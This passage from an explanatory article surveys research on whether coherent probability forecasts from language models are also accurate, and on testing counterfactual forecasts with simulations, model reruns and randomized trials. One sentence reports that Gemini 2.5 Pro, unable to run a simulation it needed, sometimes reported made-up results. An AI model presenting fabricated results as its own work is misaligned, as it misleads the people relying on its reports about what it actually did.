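The word "if" causes a similar problem. Suppose a forecaster gives a mandate a 50% chance and gives "a mandate and deaths above the threshold" a 30% chance. Her forecast for deaths above the threshold, conditional on a mandate, should be 60%. But if she reads "if the government mandates masks" as asking for an interventional forecast, she might say 40%. Multiplying 50% by 40% gives 20%, so the check shows a gap of 10 points from her 30%, even though she answered each question sensibly as she understood it.

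Language models can also answer the same question differently depending on its wording. Dragonevskiy imagines training a model on texts by two kinds of author, one asserting a claim and the other denying it. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, and that 80% of the texts asserting the claim are formal while 80% of those denying it are informal. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 80% when the question is formal and 20% when it is informal. Each answer correctly predicts the text, but a bettor could buy a $1 bet on the claim for 20 cents, sell it for 80 and keep the 60-cent difference. More data of the same kind would not help, because ordinary training never compares the two answers.

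Rounding and random variation also produce small profits. If a forecaster rounds coherent probabilities to whole percentages, no answer moves by more than half a percentage point, so the arbitrage profit per ticket is at most 0.005. A profit below that doesn't show that the forecaster's underlying probabilities are incoherent. Random variation tends to raise the measured profit, because the profit can never be negative. Andrews and Sarkar point out that averaging repeated answers and then computing the profit never gives a higher figure than computing the profit for each set of answers and averaging the results.

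Whether a forecaster passes depends on which questions she had to answer. If we ask only for P(A) and P(B|A), any two numbers between 0 and 1 are coherent, so she cannot fail. Also asking for P(A and B) makes failure possible, and further questions can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who says 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites, rewordings and weighted averages. She would fail the basic conditional check, because her answer for P(A and B) should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, not 0.5.

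Coherent answers can be wrong about the world, even when the set of questions is thorough. Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, distinguishes the distribution a forecaster uses from the one that governs what happens, and notes that coherence concerns only the first. Scoring answers against outcomes can reveal a mismatch between the two, but only for conditions that occur.

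## Experiments on whether coherence tracks accuracy

Coherent answers can be wrong, but coherence and accuracy might still be correlated. A forecaster who understands the world should give answers that are close to the truth and therefore roughly consistent with one another. If more coherent forecasters were reliably more accurate, we could use coherence to choose between forecasters on questions that will never resolve. Researchers have been testing this idea on language models since 2023.

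### The first comparisons

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants. Two of its four checks were those on opposites and rewordings. The third checked that forecasts of a total that can only grow, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, did not fall from one year to a later one. The fourth checked that P(A|B) × P(B) equalled P(B|A) × P(A), as Bayes' rule requires. The table gives the share of question sets with a strong violation, meaning one above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

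| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that move one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The stronger model did better on every check, but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks may keep exposing failures as models improve. However, their scale exaggerates the contrast because they took the square root of the gap for Bayes' rule. A gap of 4 percentage points therefore counted as a strong violation, whereas the probabilities of an event and its opposite had to add up to 20 points more or less than 100%. None of the questions had resolved, so the researchers could not compare coherence with accuracy.

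Their chess experiments show that a highly skilled program can still occasionally be grossly incoherent. Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human, rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. In 200,000 such positions, doing so changed the program's rating by more than 0.05 about 20% of the time, and by more than 0.5 about once in 1,100 positions. Letting the program search eight times as many moves cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. When the researchers searched deliberately for positions that caused failures, they found up to nine times as many as by random sampling, so a forecaster could pass a random sample of checks and still have serious faults.

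Paleka and colleagues tested in 2024 whether more coherent forecasters are also more accurate. They collected 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, and 1,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. Eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, answered these questions and thousands of sets of related ones. For each of their ten coherence checks, the researchers then calculated the correlation between forecasters' average violations and their Brier scores. The table shows these correlations, with incoherence measured by the profit in a logarithmic market. A positive correlation means that the more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

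| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| A, B given A, and "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "A and B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Opposites | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewordings | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| A as a weighted average over B and not B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks did best. One likely reason is that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything fails them but passes several of the other checks, despite its poor Brier score.

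Paleka and colleagues used ten checks, two sets of questions and two measures of incoherence, which gave them 40 correlations to choose from. The highest of 40 correlations is usually partly due to luck, and eight models is a very small sample. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, because both conditional checks had correlations of at least 0.69 on both sets of questions and by both measures.

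The researchers computed the Brier scores from the original questions, such as whether A would happen. They did not score the answers to "B given A", so the experiment does not show how accurate those answers were. The 0.92 means that forecasters whose conditional answers fitted their other answers were more accurate about unconditional questions.

### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models on a narrower task. Each model received a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, usually without the company's name, and estimated the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. They divided possible returns into four basic ranges and asked about all 14 events that can be built from them, each in a separate conversation. They did this for 100 combinations of stock and date. Across all variations, they collected 365,100 answers.

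The average arbitrage profit per ticket ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a hundredfold difference, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures were still very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The data were sufficient to tell which model was more coherent in 101 of the 105 possible pairs, but which was more accurate in only 32.

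Brier scores varied so little partly because next-day returns are very hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who ignored the recent data and gave every event its long-run frequency would score about 0.205, which is in the middle of the models' range. On this task, a model does well mainly by staying close to those frequencies, which are coherent. A model that strays from them at random becomes both less accurate and less coherent. Coherence may track accuracy less closely on questions that require knowledge beyond long-run frequencies.

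Part of the correlation follows from arithmetic. Replacing incoherent forecasts with the nearest coherent ones improves their total Brier score by at least the sum of the squared changes, however the questions resolve. A profit of 0.199 means that making Mistral's 14 answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average. Incoherence alone therefore added at least 0.2² / 14, or about 0.003, to its Brier score, which is about a seventh of the gap between the best and worst models. This arithmetic applies only when researchers score the same answers they check for coherence, so it doesn't support using coherence to assess answers to void questions.

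Memorization could also have raised the correlation. Several models were trained on data that extended beyond the test dates, and a model that had memorized what a stock did would be both accurate and perfectly coherent. Andrews and Sarkar point out this risk for the accuracy scores. The risk does not affect GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released before the test period began.

Coherence also depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. They gave GPT-OSS-120B the same questions with a short personal note added, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made its answers less coherent. Coherence fell most when the note said that the user felt optimistic about the stock, or that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. Irrelevant details could increase the arbitrage profit tenfold.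 95% of the model's answers were identical on all five attempts, so random variation was not the main cause of its incoherence.

Adding a news headline about the company also made the answers much less coherent, though a headline might well help a forecaster predict the return. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar have not shown that their ranking of the 15 models would stay the same if they asked the questions differently.

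### Coherence within a conversation

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) examined the effect of asking questions together. It used 30 tests of basic probability rules, built from questions in ForecastBench, a regularly updated collection of questions about future events. When three models answered each question in a separate conversation, most of them broke each rule in more than half of the tests. When the questions came in a single conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 10% of the tests and its smaller Gemma 4 model failed one of the 30.

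Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no set of beliefs that persists between conversations. Testing a forecaster across separate conversations is therefore more informative, since within a single conversation a model can match its earlier answers even when they were wrong.

The researchers also studied how models revise their probabilities as evidence arrives. In one task, a program generated eight fictional classes of protein and six laboratory tests, and the prompt stated how likely each test result was for each class. The model chose a test, saw the result and updated its probabilities, up to six times. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' final probability for the true class was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner's. With reasoning, recent models matched the ideal reasoner almost exactly.

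In a harder version, simulation was the only way to estimate the correct probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it sometimes reported made-up results. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

Coherence and accuracy coincide in the protein task because the prompt supplies the correct probabilities, so a model that combines them properly must get the right answer. In the researchers' other task, Twenty Questions, the model tries to identify an animal. They had no reference probabilities for this task, so they compared the model's conclusions with what followed from its own judgments about each animal. With reasoning, the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions, but a model with wrong judgments about the animals could do so too. Forecasting the effects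 of a policy is more like Twenty Questions, because reasoning and code can help a model combine its assumptions correctly, but the model isn't given correct assumptions to start from.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. They applied these classifiers in 12 models to simple statements and to conditional ones of the form "Given x, P", about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The resulting probabilities were rarely exactly coherent but usually close. The median adjustment needed to make them coherent was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject.

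Dies and colleagues call a belief stable if it survives when the model assumes other statements that it does not reject. For example, a model may believe that Oslo is in Norway but not rule out that Oslo is in Sweden, which makes the first belief fragile. They compared beliefs to which a model gave similar probabilities. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs shifted more when a user challenged them. The experiment measures how firmly a model holds a belief, and a model can hold a false belief firmly. The statements were also about established facts, so the result may not extend to forecasts.

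### Training and correcting for coherence

If incoherence is a sign of error, removing it might make forecasts more accurate. Early attempts were discouraging. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and then answer both. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on the check that compares opposite questions, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on the check that compares rewordings of the same question. Violations of Bayes' rule did not change significantly.

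Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster, which collects a model's answers to several related questions, finds the coherent probabilities that a bettor would use to exploit them, and returns those probabilities instead. The returned answers can still be incoherent. Suppose the model gives a probability of 50% for a question, 60% for a rewording of it and 70% for a rewording of the rewording. The program corrects the first answer to about 55% by comparing it with the second, and the second to about 65% by comparing it with the third, so the two still disagree. Repeating the correction up to four times made GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, more coherent on the checks that the program used, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its coherence on other checks.

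Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model to be accurate and then measured whether it had become more coherent. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small model, and trained it on about 52,000 questions made from news articles and 2,000 from Metaculus, rewarding correct answers and well-judged probabilities. The resulting model, OpenForecaster, was much more accurate than the original on new questions and competitive with far larger models.

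Chandak and colleagues then gave both versions of the model Paleka and colleagues' questions about events up to 2028. Their main text reports that coherence improved by 44% on the arbitrage measure and 19% on the sampling-noise measure, but their detailed results show only 15% and 4%. Violations of the basic conditional check fell by 15% on the arbitrage measure but only 2% on the sampling-noise measure. Violations of the check on opposites rose by 46% on the arbitrage measure. The check that had best predicted accuracy across models therefore improved only slightly when one model became much more accurate, although accuracy and coherence were measured on different questions.

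*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on correcting forecasts. The researchers had GPT-5.1, with access to web search, forecast questions from ForecastBench. For each question they generated about six related ones: its opposite, alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 forecast these separately too. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts in a group and the reasoning behind them, and to produce revised probabilities. The training rewarded accuracy, coherence and staying close to the original forecasts.

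The table shows how this and other methods changed the forecasts for 1,587 test questions. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Failures to add up to 100% | Events in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts coherent | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
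| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model, no reward for coherence | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained model, no access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Trained model, ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

Both methods that removed every violation were less accurate than averaging ten forecasts, which left about half the violations in place. Removing the reward for coherence from training made no significant difference to accuracy. Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain in accuracy, even though the forecasts remained nearly as coherent. Yuan and colleagues' method improves both coherence and accuracy, as they claim, but the results suggest that the gain in accuracy came from learning to weigh the reasoning against real outcomes. The rest of the gain in coherence neither helped nor harmed accuracy.

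These results are consistent with the theorem that every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent rival with a better total score, because the theorem concerns the total over the whole set, and Yuan and colleagues scored only the original question in each group. In their example, a forecaster puts 40% on a candidate winning by at least one point and 50% on her winning by at least five. The second event implies the first, so the forecasts conflict, and the smallest correction moves both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the correction improves the second forecast but worsens the first, which was exactly right. When GPT-5.1 made the corrections itself, even the total score was not guaranteed to improve, because the theorem does not guarantee that every coherent set scores better.

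Corrections can make a conditional forecast less accurate in the same way. In the earlier example, a forecaster gives 40% to A, 50% to B given A, and 30% to both, and Paleka and colleagues' method changes these to 43.5%, 56.7% and 24.7%. If the true probabilities were 40%, 50% and 20%, only the forecast for both was wrong, but the correction moved the conditional forecast from the true 50% to 56.7%. If A doesn't happen, no outcome will reveal this error. Yuan and colleagues included no conditional questions among their related questions, so their experiment does not show how often this would happen.

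### Changing a fact and changing it back

Lin and colleagues tested double counterfactual consistency on problems with known answers. Six small models answered each problem three times: as written, with a fact changed, and with the fact restored. Lin and colleagues compared how often the first and third answers matched with how often the first was correct. On GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, most models were more accurate than consistent. On CruxEval, which asks what short computer programs do, they were generally more consistent than accurate. On MATH, which contains harder competition problems, they did badly on both measures. Lin and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised many of the arithmetic problems, which would let them answer correctly without being able to handle a change.

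They also used the test to select answers, asking a model to try again until its first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. On arithmetic problems with an added condition that changed the answer, selection made the models substantially more accurate, and training them to be consistent helped slightly more. On programming problems with an altered premise, the two Llama models improved but the others often got worse. On the standard arithmetic problems, selection helped little or not at all once the models had been shown worked examples.

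These experiments come closer to counterfactual forecasting than the others because some scored problems asked the model to reason from an altered premise. But the scores covered only the model's answer to the problem it was given, not the intermediate answer it produced after changing a fact itself. An arithmetic problem also contains everything needed to solve it, whereas a question about a policy that no government adopted depends on facts about the world that the question leaves out.

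### From resolved questions to void ones

Every correlation between coherence and forecasting accuracy in these studies comes from questions that resolved. To rely on coherence for void questions, we have to assume that the same relationship holds. Andrews and Sarkar measured coherence without outcomes by asking GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, on condition that the stock was still listed. The arbitrage profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, over three times the profit for next-day forecasts. Without outcomes, we cannot tell whether the forecasts were also less accurate or whether the unfamiliar wording confused the model.

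Differences in general ability can also make coherence appear to track accuracy. Suppose an old model has a Brier score of 0.20 and an average arbitrage profit of 0.06, a newer one has 0.17 and 0.04, and the newest has 0.14 and 0.02. Coherence and accuracy are perfectly correlated across the three. But if we made ten versions of the newest model with different instructions, the most coherent version might be no more accurate than the rest. Coherence would then help us distinguish new models from old ones, which we can already do, but it wouldn't help us decide which version's answers to trust.

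Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. For comparison, they correlated Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and got 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Both figures are well below those for the conditional check. We calculate from these numbers that, after adjusting for exam results, the conditional check's correlation with Brier scores would be at least 0.88 on the platform questions and 0.65 on the news questions, however closely the check and the exam were related. So the check measures something that the exam does not. That could still be general forecasting ability, which an exam measures poorly. For example, step-by-step reasoning might make the same model both more accurate and more coherent.

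To separate coherence from ability, a researcher could train many copies of one model on the same resolved questions, choosing at random how strongly to reward each copy for coherence. If the more coherent copies were then more accurate on new questions, ability could not explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment when they compared training with and without the coherence reward, and the reward showed no benefit for accuracy. An easier alternative is to check whether a single forecaster makes larger errors on the groups of questions where its answers conflict most, after allowing for how hard other forecasters found the same questions.

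For void questions, the researcher would also need to score the conditional forecasts themselves. She could take conditional questions whose conditions did occur and hide their outcomes until the final test. Choosing these questions at random would make the test too easy, because they would resemble the ones in training. Void questions can differ more, since governments reject some policies for being unusual. A better test would hide the outcomes for whole categories of questions, such as all those about policies that forecasters had thought unlikely to pass.

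Accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to accuracy on conditional ones when the condition is unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives A a 2% chance and "A and B" a 1% chance, so that coherence requires 50% for B given A. If the 2% is right but the true chance of "A and B" is 0.5%, the right conditional forecast is 25%. The error on "A and B" adds 0.000025 to the forecaster's expected Brier score, far too little to notice, but it makes the conditional forecast 25 percentage points too high. The forecaster would look both accurate and coherent. To measure the larger error directly, someone would have to collect many similar cases in which the unlikely condition occurred, or bring it about.

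## Tests in worlds and systems that can be run again

In a computer simulation, a researcher can create almost any condition, including unlikely policies that few governments would try just to test a forecast. She saves the state of the simulated world, copies it, changes one thing in the copy and lets both versions run. A forecaster who has not seen the changed version predicts what happens in it, and the researcher scores the prediction against the result.

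### Fixed and fresh random draws

Most simulations use random numbers, for example to decide whether a sick person infects a neighbour. The computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. A researcher who changes the simulation and runs it again therefore has to choose whether to use the original seed or a new one.

Suppose 900 people fall ill in a simulated outbreak in which schools stay open. The researcher reruns it with the schools closed and the same random draws, and 700 people fall ill, so closing the schools would have prevented 200 cases in this outbreak. If she instead runs the closed-schools version 1,000 times with new seeds, the average might be 400. This interventional answer is the number of cases to expect if someone closes the schools in a county like this one. It is far below 700 because the original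 outbreak had unlucky draws, which the new seeds replace. Only a rerun with the original draws gives a counterfactual about that particular outbreak. In the two-coin example described earlier, such a rerun leaves the hidden coin as it fell and turns over the visible one, and the result shows at once whether model A or model B is running.

Reusing the seed is not always enough. If closing the schools cancels one meeting, the program may use one fewer random number, so every later event gets a number that went to a different event in the original run. Someone at the other end of the county might then fall ill only because the numbers shifted. Programmers can avoid this by giving each possible event its own random number.

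The single-case answer also depends on how the programmer used the random numbers. In one program, patients who draw low numbers might recover with or without a drug. In another, patients with low numbers might recover only with the drug, and those with high numbers only without it. Both programs can fit the same trial data, as both coin models did. A rerun gives a definite answer about the program, but applying that answer to real patients requires the same untestable cross-world assumptions.

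Fixed draws help even when measuring average effects. If the number of cases has a standard deviation of 200 in both versions, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 283. If sharing the draws makes the two results correlate at 0.8, it falls to about 126, and the researcher needs only a fifth as many pairs of runs for the same precision.

Fresh seeds also let a researcher run a simulation 1,000 times and score a forecast by the squared difference between it and the event's observed frequency. Scoring against a frequency, instead of the single outcome a real event provides, almost eliminates the part of the Brier score that even the correct probability would incur. For an event that happens half the time, 1,000 runs estimate the probability with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a forecast error of five points can be detected on a single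 question.

### People's forecasts in simulated worlds

IARPA's FOCUS programme used simulations to study how people reason about the past. Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* (2020) describes the first round, in which forecasters read a report on one complete run of a simulated world and then estimated how it would have gone if something had been different. In one case, a 57-page report covered 500 turns of Civilization V, a computer game about building empires, in which the Inca became by far the strongest power. The forecasters had to say whether the Inca would still have become by far the strongest if the river around their capital had been dry from the start.

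Four teams took part. The control group was made up of Mercyhurst University students training to be intelligence analysts. The Good Judgment team had 30 "superforecasters", who had scored in the top 2% in earlier tournaments about real events. Over a year they answered about 100 questions on four simulations, including Civilization V and a pandemic called PurplePox. Their accuracy score was 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's. A team from the research company Raytheon BBN scored 0.37 above it, and a team from Charles River Analytics did about as well as the students.

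These figures don't show which methods work, because the teams differed in who was on them. Good Judgment chose people with outstanding records. Raytheon BBN advertised for volunteers in Dayton, Ohio, screened them with intelligence and personality tests, and taught them an eight-step procedure that alternated between individual and group work. Either the screening or the procedure could explain its lead over the students.

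Knowing the subject helped less than one might expect. PurplePox was the hardest simulation, partly because forecasters had to use data from one county to predict the effect of closing schools across a whole island. Epidemiologists who volunteered to advise the superforecasters also made their own predictions, which Barbara Mellers, a psychologist on the project, called "way off". In a 2019 interview with Robert Wiblin, *Philip Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, her colleague Philip Tetlock said that some people who knew Civilization V well made poor forecasts about it, while others who knew little about the game but understood a few simple statistical rules did reasonably well.

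The rules prohibited machine learning and did not let teams run altered games, but teams could run 50 ordinary ones. Ezra Karger, an economist on the Good Judgment team, started one forecast by counting how often civilizations reached various population sizes in those games. With six players in each game, he had 300 cases. He considered the dry river only after that. An analyst who asks how the Cold War would have gone under another president can't count outcomes this way, because the Cold War happened only once.

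The organisers worked out the right answers by averaging over many reruns, so the target is closer to an interventional forecast than to a counterfactual about the run described in the report. If the Inca won partly through a few lucky battles, a forecaster had to notice the luck and then disregard it, because most reruns would not repeat it, whereas a historian asking about one war usually wants to hold that luck fixed.

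*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) reports a related study that IARPA funded through Raytheon BBN. Teams of three each answered 18 counterfactual questions about one of five simulations, most of them games. The study compared ways of combining the members' forecasts. Compared with a simple average, including each person's first forecast as well as the final one lowered the error score by 0.0066, while giving more weight to members with higher "factual outcome accuracy" raised it by 0.0019. That label probably refers to the first step of the procedure, in which participants identified what had happened in the original run. If so, the people who did best at that step were no better at answering the counterfactual questions. Both differences are very small, and the paper gives no margins of error.

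IARPA credits FOCUS with improving analysts' ability to learn from the past. The accuracy figures from the first round, though, concern only the simulations.

### Language models and Freeciv

Karger later helped to write *ForecastBench-Sim*, which puts similar questions to language models. Software agents play against one another in Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. A model receives a report on the first 60 turns, with roughly 300 lines of tables and six maps, and predicts what will happen 30 to 210 turns later. One question asks whether a civilization called the Komi, which starts with 19 cities, will have more than 25 at turn 240. The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities, drawn from 11 worlds.

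The models did poorly even at ordinary forecasting. Among nine models with complete results, average Brier scores on the yes-or-no questions, where lower is better, ran from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The nine models' combined average was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead but 0.287 for events 150 turns ahead, which is worse than always answering 50%. The models made few errors on questions about the situation at turn 60, so they had not misread the reports.

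For the intervention tests, the researchers copied the saved game at turn 60, either switched one civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury, and let the game continue. Each model made one forecast without information about the change and another with it, and the researchers compared both with what happened in the altered game. A positive gain means the second forecast was closer. All nine models had positive average gains, between 0.029 and 0.057 for the republic and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold.

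These tests check interventional forecasts. The models receive no record of the original game after turn 60, so they have no particular course of events to preserve in the altered one.

A positive gain also doesn't prove that a model predicted the intervention's effect correctly. Suppose an event has a 70% chance whether or not the civilization becomes a republic. A model forecasts 30% at first and 60% once it is told about the republic. Its expected Brier score improves by 0.4² − 0.1² = 0.15, even though it predicted a large effect where there was none. The researchers could detect this by also scoring both forecasts against the outcome in the original world. If the model is right about the effect, its second forecast should score worse there than its first.

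The gold test is also weak because a model needs little causal insight to predict that a civilization given an extra 500 gold will be richer soon afterwards. In the sample report, the three civilizations with any money had between 261 and 455 gold, so the extra gold would at least double what each of them held.

The researchers also checked whether simply adding an "if" clause changes a model's answers. They gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that is not one of the nine, a condition that altered nothing. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.165, almost the same as its 0.169 with no condition. With the real switch to a republic, its score worsened sharply to 0.360. This supports the researchers' conclusion that Opus was responding to the content of the condition, not to its wording.

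It does not show that the response was correct, and the paper does not specify which world's outcomes were used to calculate the 0.360. If they came from the original world, a high score does not count against the model, because a forecast that correctly allows for a large change should fit the unchanged world badly. If they came from the altered world, the forecasts were considerably worse than saying 50% every time, whereas the nine models made gains.

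Models that forecast well in Freeciv tend to forecast real events well too. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between Brier scores on the simulated questions and on real ones from ForecastBench was 0.43. It was 0.63 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.17 for events 150 turns ahead. But the simulated scores correlated about as strongly (0.48) with an index of general AI ability, so the 0.43 correlation may mostly reflect general ability. That correlation also comes entirely from unconditional questions. Measuring a similar one for interventions would require real interventions with known results.

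*ForecastBench-Sim* describes its intervention runs as demonstrations, too small to serve as a full benchmark. It also warns that skill in a simplified world with fixed rules and rule-based opponents may not carry over to a world with adaptive, human-like opponents. In a pilot with ten people, the group's average forecast was no better than assigning equal probability to each possible answer.

### Replaying one second of traffic

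*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests counterfactuals about single episodes. A driving world model is an AI system that generates video of what a car's camera will see next. Developers often describe these models as capable of counterfactual prediction because users can enter a different action and get a different video.

Suppose a car is approaching a junction when another vehicle emerges from a side street. We want to know what the car's camera would have recorded if the car had accelerated. The usual procedure gives the model the video from before the vehicle appeared and the car's new path. The model does not get the rest of the recording, so nothing in its input shows that a vehicle was about to emerge, and it may produce a plausible video of an empty junction.

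This would be a problem even for an ideal forecaster. If a vehicle emerges from such side streets one time in five, the right forecast from the earlier video alone is 20%. For someone who has watched the whole recording, and knows that the vehicle was on its way regardless, the right answer is close to 100%. Zhang and colleagues write the difference as

P(Y under the new action | history) versus P(Y under the new action | history and what happened next).

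The first is an interventional forecast and the second a counterfactual.

The researchers built 186 cases in the CARLA driving simulator and ran each one three times. The first run was the original episode. The second replayed the same world with the camera car taking a different action, which gave the true counterfactual. The third used the new action but left out the event, such as an emerging vehicle. Each video had 1.5 seconds of shared history and one second to predict. A prediction scored 1 if it resembled the true counterfactual as closely as possible, 0 if it matched the version without the event, and 0.5 if it was equally similar to both.

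With the usual procedure, the world models Vista and DrivingWorld scored 0.38 and 0.31 overall, so their videos looked more like the world in which the event never happened. To supply the missing evidence, Zhang and colleagues estimated how far away each object in the recording was, redrew the objects from the camera's new position, and had the world model fill in whatever the recording did not show. The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. A second similarity measure gave comparable results.

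Almost all of that improvement came from redrawing the recorded objects, which brought Vista to 0.68 before the model itself contributed anything. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether world models can infer hidden causes, but it shows how much a counterfactual can depend on information that an ordinary forecast leaves out. For example, someone who asks whether deaths would have passed a threshold without a mask mandate should use what happened under the mandate, such as the arrival of a new variant.

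The driving cases are easier to predict because the other vehicles follow fixed scripts whatever the camera car does. This is reasonable over a single second, since drivers need about that long to react. But over three months of a pandemic, people would react to the absence of a mandate in many ways, so a forecaster could not copy most of the original history.

### Rerunning a language model

A language model is a real system that researchers can run again as often as they like. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses such reruns to test claims about why a model behaved as it did. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that produces random numbers and gave the range of possible values as 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The cause was the names of the code's two parameters, "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in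 26 of 30 responses with those names, and in one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

To find such cases, the researchers sampled 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users. A second AI system looked for unexpected behaviour, proposed causes, and ran 5 to 15 experiments that each edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour occurred. The researchers used these results to make claims that a particular edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 points and as false if it moved by 15 or less. The false claims were plausible, since the second system had chosen to test them.

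The gap between the thresholds reduces errors due to chance, since with 30 responses per prompt, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. But the gap also excludes moderate effects from the test, and an edit that really shifts the behaviour by five points counts as having no effect. Because the researchers drew fresh responses each time, their results show how often a behaviour occurs, not whether a particular response would have been different.

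They first used the claims to test three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. An AI predictor read a conversation and estimated the probability that a claim about it was true, with or without one of the tools. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for both models the predictors had to explain, and for predictors from three companies. The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit changed, but hardly ever linked them. For one tool, an explicit statement that one caused the other appeared for only 0.6% of the claims whose edits had an effect.

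Karvonen and colleagues got better results by training two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved considerably on new cases, including conversations from a source not used in training, and came close to matching Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that read the same conversations. The improvement does not seem to have come from introspection, because in a separate experiment with two small models, each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other could predict its own.

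When models were trained to write explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors on new cases but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident counterfactual claims that were often wrong. A reader who couldn't rerun the model would have had trouble telling these explanations from good ones.

### Problems with computed answers

Some benchmarks use a small causal system, rather than a simulated world, so that counterfactual questions have exact answers. CounterBench (2025) contains 1,000 counterfactual questions, many with nonsense variable names so that models cannot rely on facts learned in training. Most of the models tested did little better than guessing. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha et al., 2025) used short programs with a hidden variable. The model had to infer the hidden value from the program's output, change an input and work out the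 new output. Accuracy was 25–40% lower than on versions that did not require the inference, even for strong models of the time such as o4-mini.

Newer models may well do better, and training on such problems helped. These tests isolate one skill that counterfactual forecasting needs, which is drawing the right conclusion from a known causal model. They don't test whether a forecaster can find the right model.

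### Randomized trials as a second branch

Outside a computer, the closest thing to a rerun is a randomized trial, in which the untreated group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated group without treatment. Like rerunning a simulation with fresh random seeds, a trial gives only an average outcome.

Researchers can also use trials to test methods of estimating what would have happened without the treatment. In a within-study comparison, they keep the trial's treated group, replace its control group with a comparison group from another source, and try to reproduce the trial's result. The best-known example is Robert LaLonde's *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). In a randomized trial of a job-training programme, men who received training later earned $886 a year more than those who did not. When LaLonde replaced the control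 group with men from a national household survey, the trained men appeared to earn $15,578 less, because the men in the survey had been much better off to begin with. Standard statistical corrections reduced the error, but the estimates varied greatly with the method and the comparison group.

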